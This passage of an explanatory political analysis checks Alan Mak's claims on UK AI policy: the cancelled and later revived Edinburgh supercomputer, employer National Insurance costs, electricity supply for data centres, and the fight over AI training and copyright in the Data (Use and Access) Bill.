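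Mak complained about the Sovereign AI Unit's cost and complexity, but an objection to "picking winners" would have suited his politics better. He had long opposed the practice, and the unit exists to do it with public money. The objection would have been awkward for him, though, because the managers of his own proposed funds would also have had to pick winners.

Kyle replied effectively to Mak's criticism of the jargon. "It was not Labour's report but Matt Clifford's report", he told Mak, and the phrases Mak had mocked do all appear in Clifford's recommendations. However, Clifford had borrowed some of them from the Labour government he was writing for, since "missions" was Labour's name for its five main goals. Kyle also left Mak's better points unanswered. The funding and much of the detail were missing from the government's response to the report, which ministers, not Clifford, had written.

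### The £1.3 billion supercomputer dispute

Mak's most serious accusation was that Labour had cut £1.3 billion of computing projects soon after taking office. About £800 million of this was for an exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, and £500 million was for the AI Research Resource. An exascale machine can do at least a billion billion calculations per second at the high precision scientists need for work such as climate modelling.

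Mak was broadly right to say that Clifford's report supported both the AI Research Resource and the exascale supercomputer. Clifford wanted a much larger AI Research Resource. He had not reviewed computing for purposes other than AI, but he noted a "well-established case" for an exascale machine and asked the government to resolve the matter as soon as possible.

| Date | Decision | Sum |
|---|---|---|
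| March 2023 | The Conservative Budget promises an exascale machine and an AI Research Resource | About £900 million |
| November 2023 | The Autumn Statement adds money for AI computing | £500 million |
| Summer 2024 | Labour shelves the Edinburgh machine and the extra AI computing | £1.3 billion |
| June 2025 | Labour revives the Edinburgh project | Up to £750 million |
| July 2025 | Labour publishes its plan for public computing to 2030, including Edinburgh | Up to £2 billion |

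Mak and Kyle disagreed about whether the money had ever existed. In January Kyle called the project "a fraud committed on the scientific community". In May 2025 Mak told the Commons that the Conservatives had "fully funded" it. Kyle replied that his department had received "not a single letter" from the Treasury about the money, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the exchange.

Much of this dispute stems from how Britain sets public spending. A chancellor can announce a project in a Budget, but a department needs an allocation before it can spend the money. The Conservatives' last Spending Review, in 2021, set budgets only until March 2025, and most of the cost of the Edinburgh machine would have come after that. The previous government had publicly backed the project, but on this evidence DSIT probably did not have the full sum in its budget, so "fully funded" was too strong.

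Kyle's word "fraud" was also too strong, because it implies an intention to deceive. Sunak's ministers had publicly chosen Edinburgh as the site in October 2023, and the university had spent £31 million on a building for the computer. Neither man produced a Treasury letter or an approved business case in these exchanges, either of which would show how much DSIT had permission to spend.

Mak also counted the £500 million for AI computing twice in his January speech, first as money the Conservatives had "provided" and then as part of the £1.3 billion that Labour had cut. Labour could cancel the money only if the Conservatives had promised it but not yet delivered it.

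### Who brought the Edinburgh machine back?

Mak claimed the credit for the Conservatives after Labour revived the project. In July 2025 he wrote that ministers had changed course "only after a relentless six-month campaign from the Conservatives". On his website, Alan Mak (2025) described a U-turn "forced by the Conservatives".

Mak had pressed the point in the Commons in January, February and May. But Labour had a large majority and was not at risk of losing a vote on the supercomputer. Other pressures were at least as strong. Clifford, the government's adviser, had asked for a decision, and the university was lobbying for the machine. ARCHER2, the national supercomputer already at Edinburgh, was nearing the end of its life, and ministers had extended it only to November 2026. The announcement came in the week of the Spending Review, the normal time to fund a project of this size. Mak's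 campaign may have helped, but the timing does not show that it was decisive.

His claim in July 2025 that the delay had caused "irreparable harm" was premature, and he gave no example. Edinburgh's researchers have had more reason to complain since then. EPCC (2026), the university's supercomputing centre, reported in its autumn newsletter that the search for a supplier had begun only at the end of July 2026. It expects to choose one in early 2027 and open the service in the first quarter of 2028, more than 12 months after ARCHER2 closes. Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, called the decision to close ARCHER2 so early inexplicable and blamed UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funding agency.

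That gap harms scientists who depend on the national service, although keeping ARCHER2 open for longer would have reduced the harm. According to Parsons, the delay has had one benefit, because it has given researchers time to adapt much of their software to the type of chip the new machine will use. The harm is not irreparable, but research groups may lose a year of work or have to find computing time elsewhere.

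Construction is well under way, and EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) reports that the steel frame was complete by 22 September 2026. The project is now called the Next National Supercomputer, and EPCC will not know its full specification until it has chosen a supplier. Mak wrote that Labour had reinstated the "National Exascale Supercomputer", but it is not yet certain that the new machine will reach exascale speed.

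Labour has since committed well over the £1.3 billion it cut. *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 it announced a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan, with a supercomputer due in 2030. *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (Astro Awani, 2026) reports that the plan includes a new £750 million for a national AI supercomputer. This appears to be a second machine, although it costs the same as the one in Edinburgh. Mak was right that Labour's first decision set British computing back, but by 2026 he could no longer fairly accuse Labour of spending less than the Conservatives had promised.

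### The National Insurance figures

Mak's other main charge was that Labour had taxed the technology industry while claiming to support it. In the October 2024 Budget, Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, raised the National Insurance contributions that employers pay on their staff's wages. In April 2025 the rate rose from 13.8 to 15 per cent, and employers began paying it on earnings above £5,000 a year instead of £9,100.

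Mak described the cost of the tax in three ways. In November 2024 he told the Commons that workers would lose "nearly £800 each per year", and attributed the figure to Kyle's department. In January he said the tax punished "every tech worker" by £900 a year and asked Kyle to apologise for a "wage cut". In his newspaper article that week, he wrote that the tax "costs employers £900 more annually".

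The size of Mak's figure is reasonable. Under the new rules, an employer pays about £800 more for someone earning £24,500 and £900 for someone earning £32,850. For a software developer on £50,000, the increase is about £1,106, so his figure was too low for many technology jobs.

His description of who pays was less accurate. Employers pay the increase, and no one's salary fell automatically in April 2025. But employers can pass the cost on over time through smaller pay rises. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, assumed that workers would bear 60 per cent of the cost through lower real wages in the first year and 76 per cent from the second. On a £900 increase, that is about £540, then £684. The article described a cost to employers that also hurts employees, which was closer to the truth than the "wage cut" he described in the Commons.

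Mak also asked how a "lean start-up" could survive the tax. Many of the smallest start-ups gained from the Budget, because Reeves raised the amount eligible employers can deduct from their bill, from £5,000 to £10,500. A company with five staff on £40,000 each pays about £570 a year less than before, but one with 100 staff on the same salary pays roughly £88,000 more, enough to employ almost two more people. This supports Mak's argument about growing companies. In March 2025 he cited a founder who had gone from two employees to more than 100 in five years and was now looking abroad to expand. But Kyle replied to similar questions that the Conservatives wanted the benefits of the Budget without saying how they would pay for them.

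### Energy and the "brink of blackouts"

Mak said little about energy. In the January debate he argued that AI companies needed more electricity for data centres, claimed that Labour's policy was "taking our country to the brink of blackouts", and asked Kyle to guarantee a reliable supply. He gave no figures, either then or when he repeated the warning on his website. As technology spokesman he took no recorded position on electricity prices or the target of net zero emissions by 2050.

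He was right about the demand for electricity. The Edinburgh supercomputer will have 24 megawatts available, which EPCC estimates is about 14 times Edinburgh Airport's average consumption. The planned data centre at Culham could eventually use 500 megawatts, more than 20 times as much.

The blackout claim had some basis in recent news. On 8 January 2025, five days before the debate, the National Energy System Operator, which balances supply and demand on the grid, appealed to generators for extra power to cover a cold evening. It got the power, and no homes lost their supply. The operator had forecast a spare margin of 5.2 gigawatts, or 8.8 per cent, for that winter, which was more than the year before, and it forecast 6.1 gigawatts for the following winter. One tight evening did not put Britain on the brink of blackouts. Labour had also been in office for only six months, and power stations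 take years to build. Britain's last coal plant closed in September 2024, to meet a deadline the Conservatives had set.

Price and access to the grid are bigger obstacles for a data centre than blackouts. In 2023, under the Conservatives, British industry paid the highest electricity prices in the International Energy Agency's comparison, about four times the American price. Developers can also wait years for a grid connection. Kyle did not answer Mak's question about supply in the debate, but the government has since acknowledged both problems in its policies. It has promised growth zones faster access to power, with discounted electricity for those in Scotland and north-east England, and it wants small nuclear reactors to meet some of the demand.

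These measures had not solved the problem by autumn 2026, when Narayan, Labour's own AI minister, cited an energy shortage as one reason nobody could build superintelligence in Britain. Mak was therefore right to ask for a guaranteed supply, though his supporting claim about blackouts was exaggerated.

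## What was his position on AI and copyright?

Mak attacked Labour's plan for AI and copyright but never said what rule he would replace it with. When three MPs from three parties pressed him for an alternative in a February 2025 debate, he replied that the decision was the government's. In later votes, he supported making AI developers disclose what they train on, which is the closest he came to a policy.

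### One songwriter, three rules

Companies train AI models on large amounts of text, images and sound, much of it under copyright. Suppose a songwriter has put 40 of her recordings online, and a company wants to train a music-generating model on them. Training requires copying the recordings, and copyright gives her control over copying. Whether the company can copy them without her permission depends on the law.

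| Rule | What the company may do | What the songwriter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Permission required | Nothing until she agrees | Name a price or refuse |
| Opt-out | Use every recording she has not reserved | Mark each recording she wants to keep out |
| Free exception | Use all 40 without asking or paying | Take them offline or charge for access |

British law already required permission for commercial training in the UK. A 2014 exception covers only non-commercial research. But the company could train its model in a country with looser rules, and the songwriter would struggle to find out whether it had used her work.

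The opt-out is hard to operate. A copyright holder can put a notice on her own website, but not on a copy of her work that a fan has uploaded elsewhere. The usual notice is a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated programs should leave alone. Chris Bryant, the minister for data protection, told MPs that robots.txt did not work because it could in effect wipe a person from the internet.

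The Labour government opened a consultation on AI and copyright on 17 December 2024. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the consultation offered four options: leave the law alone, require licences in all cases, create a broad exception, or create an exception with an opt-out and rules on transparency. Ministers preferred the last option.

### Why the fight moved to the Data Bill

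The Data (Use and Access) Bill was mostly about digital identity, health records and a map of underground pipes. It closely followed a Conservative bill that fell when Sunak called the 2024 election, and it did not contain the opt-out. In January 2025 Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent peer, persuaded the Lords to add copyright clauses. LBC's *MPs* (2025) reports that some would explicitly subject AI companies to UK copyright law wherever they were based. Others required the companies to be open about the works they used.

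Kidron's tactic made sense, because the Data Bill was already halfway through Parliament and a separate copyright bill might have been years away. Ministers wanted to wait for the consultation and then legislate on everything at once. John Whittingdale, a former Conservative culture secretary, thought her clauses clarified existing law, while Bryant said they changed it. Bryant was right about AI training abroad, because British copyright law did not generally apply to it.

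### The debate of 12 February 2025

The bill reached its second reading, the first full Commons debate, with 13 days of the consultation left. Mak called Labour's approach to AI and copyright "a total failure" (Parallel Parliament, *Second Reading*, 2025). He complained that the consultation had come late and without an impact assessment. He said the creative industries, worth £124 billion a year and employing more than 2.4 million people, had unanimously rejected the proposals.

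The £124 billion is the output of the whole sector, the largest part of which is software and computer services. The figure reflects the sector's importance but doesn't measure how much an opt-out would cost it. Mak's claim that all 2.4 million workers would "be damaged" went too far, since many of them write software and some build AI.

His argument about Europe was stronger. He warned that an opt-out could bring Britain close to the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which had left people unsure what counts as a valid reservation of rights. In September 2024 a Hamburg court suggested that a notice in ordinary language might be enough, which would require developers to interpret written notices on millions of websites. But Conservative ministers had voted for the directive in 2019, before deciding not to adopt it after Brexit. Mak also overstated his point by the end of the speech, when he said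 that Labour had already "aligned Britain" with the EU's approach. He repeated this on his website as one of Labour's "eight acts of harm", although ministers had not yet changed any law.

Pete Wishart of the Scottish National Party then asked whether Mak was against the opt-out. Mak answered that the creative industries were "telling us that that solution is not fit for purpose". Kyle pointed out that this was not an answer and asked twice more, the second time for a yes or no. "There is no point asking me questions—I am not in government," Mak replied. When Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, invited him to clarify, he said that the government should bring forward its proposal and that "once the consultation closes, we will respond".

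Oppositions often wait in this way, with good reason. They have few staff and no civil servants, and a consultation may turn up evidence that changes their minds. Ben Spencer, Mak's junior colleague, argued that it would be unreasonable to make a "unilateral declaration" on such a complicated matter while the consultation was open, and that any British rule had to work alongside those of other countries.

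But Mak had already called the proposal a failure, and MPs were only asking whether he opposed its central idea. Collins said plainly that her party opposed it. Whittingdale, speaking for himself from the Conservative back benches, also opposed it, saying that the opt-out reversed "the whole principle of copyright law" and that he would prefer an opt-in or licensing. Mak's reason for waiting no longer applied after 25 February, when the consultation closed. He stayed in the job for almost five more months, but did not answer the question in his Commons speeches from that time, as collected by Parallel Parliament.

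The choice was awkward for Mak because a free exception would have suited his long-standing view that rules should not hold back new technology, but his 2016 pamphlet had also called for strong protection of intellectual property. At the end of the debate, Bryant made fun of him by saying he had asked ChatGPT for Mak's views on copyright and it had found none.

### What he did support

In February, Mak asked ministers to respond faster to their consultation and to publish an impact assessment, and he backed a Conservative proposal for international technical standards on watermarks.

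A watermark is a mark hidden in a digital file. In the songwriter's recordings, it could let a developer's software identify the owner and the terms of use. In a model's output, it could show that a machine made the music. Mak did not explain which use he had in mind, but called the standards "one way to resolve" the problem. They would help to enforce a rule once Parliament had chosen one, but would not determine what a company may do with a recording that carries no watermark, which is the main difference between an opt-out and a permission rule.

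The proposal was also close to Labour's thinking. Bryant hoped for a simple system of "digital fingerprinting" that would let artists refuse AI training on their work or agree to it for a fee, and he told Whittingdale that ministers would not go ahead with an opt-out unless it worked in practice.

### The Conservatives' own attempt

In June 2022 Boris Johnson's government announced a text-and-data-mining exception, which would have let anyone copy works for computer analysis, including commercial AI training. Copyright owners could have charged for access to their work but could not have opted out. For the songwriter with 40 recordings online, this would have been worse than the plan Mak attacked in 2025.

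Musicians, publishers and peers objected, and in February 2023 ministers told MPs they would not proceed with the exception. Whittingdale said in the 2025 debate that the government had dropped it because it would "drive a coach and horses through copyright law". He also said the Conservatives had not acted because they thought the law was already clear. That explanation is incomplete, because after dropping the exception Sunak's government asked AI companies and rights holders to agree a voluntary code, and announced in February 2024 that the talks had failed.

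Mak accused Labour of "dither and delay" for taking about five months to open a consultation. But his own party had gone 17 months between dropping its exception and losing office without settling on a replacement. James Frith, a Labour MP, made much the same complaint during Mak's speech, and Whittingdale later conceded that the Conservatives had not acted. Mak had no ministerial responsibility for copyright and cannot take much of the blame, but his record in opposition would have been stronger if he had mentioned his party's delay.

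### How Mak voted

The government removed Kidron's clauses in committee, according to Decision Marketing's *Data reforms inch closer but Govt fails to defuse AI row*. When the bill returned to the full Commons on 7 May 2025, Collins tried to restore part of them with new clause 2. Under the clause, ministers would have to make AI companies with links to the UK follow British copyright law, wherever they trained their models (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

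MPs rejected it by 286 votes to 88. TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2025) records six Conservatives, including Whittingdale, as voting in favour and the other 115, including Mak, as absent. Mak was in the Commons that day to give the Conservative speech at third reading, the bill's last main stage. Since so many of his colleagues also missed the vote, the party had probably decided to abstain.

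In that speech Mak said Labour had "let down our content creators". The charge is hard to reconcile with his failure to vote for a clause meant to protect them. He gave no reason for not supporting it, though he could have argued that Britain would struggle to enforce its law on training done in California, or that developers might keep their products out of the country.

Mak did get the impact assessment he wanted. Bryant proposed a new clause requiring ministers to assess the economic effects of all four options, and MPs approved it without a vote, according to TheyWorkForYou.

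The Lords then sent the bill back several times with new versions of Kidron's demands. The table combines vote counts from TheyWorkForYou and from Beyond the Vote's *Data Use and Access Bill* (2025) and *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025), which covers the June vote.

| Date in 2025 | What peers wanted | With the government | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Developers to disclose the copyright works they use (amendment 49B) | 294 | 168 |
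| 22 May | A revised duty to disclose (49D) | 195 | 124 |
| 3 June | A draft bill on AI and copyright, to a fixed timetable (49F) | 317 | 185 |
| 10 June | The same draft bill; ministers offered concessions instead | 303 | 189 |

The Conservatives had stopped abstaining. According to TheyWorkForYou, Mak and 92 colleagues voted to keep the peers' amendment on 14 May, and he was one of 97 who did so on 10 June. On 22 May, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of his speech, Spencer argued that the government had no excuses left for refusing the disclosure duty.

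Ministers had a reasonable objection to the draft bill. In the debate recorded by Westminster Brief (2025), the minister said that no government would want Parliament to dictate the timetable and contents of a future bill. Ministers had a weaker case against disclosure. Kyle wanted to leave it to a later, comprehensive law, but the songwriter cannot enforce her existing rights without knowing who has copied her songs.

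These votes show that Mak was willing to put a legal duty on AI developers, even though he had called regulation a last resort in January. But disclosure can accompany any of the three rules, and Labour's opt-out plan included it too, so the votes do not show whether he would have made the company ask the songwriter first.

In July, Mak reviewed Labour's first year for ConservativeHome. He wrote of an "urgent need" to protect the creative sector from "overzealous AI models" and complained that Labour had left technology companies in uncertainty, but he still did not say how he would satisfy both.

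### The Act and what followed

Peers gave way in June 2025, and the bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act that month without a disclosure duty or any change to the rules on training. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026) explains that, in return, ministers had to publish the impact assessment and a wider report on AI and copyright by 18 March 2026. They had nine months to do so, instead of the twelve allowed by Bryant's original clause.

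Labour was already backing away from the opt-out. In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords] Debate* (2025), the Labour MP Anneliese Midgley quotes a newspaper report that the opt-out was no longer Kyle's preferred option. The March 2026 report confirmed the change. Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle as technology secretary, said the government "no longer has a preferred option", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026).

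Only 3 per cent of respondents backed the opt-out. Most of the 11,520 responses reflected the views of rights holders, and many used template letters, so the result does not measure public opinion. But some AI developers and researchers also disliked the plan, because other countries' rules were looser. Mak had been right that the proposal was unpopular and that ministers would need "many months" to respond, since they took almost thirteen.

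The impact assessment he had asked for did not settle the matter. Ministers concluded that they had "limited and uncertain evidence" about how copyright affects AI in Britain, and that looser rules might not attract much investment. They said they would not reform the law until they were confident of the results. Meanwhile, they planned to work with industry on voluntary good practice for disclosure and to leave licensing to the market. They also proposed to end copyright in computer-generated works with no human author. The law firm Osborne Clarke expected a consultation in summer 2026 on digital replicas (AI copies of a person's voice or face).

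The rules on training had apparently not changed by autumn 2026, when Narayan was still citing copyright law as a barrier to building frontier models in Britain. A company that wants to train on the songwriter's recordings in the UK still needs her permission, but it has no general duty to tell her if it has already used them.
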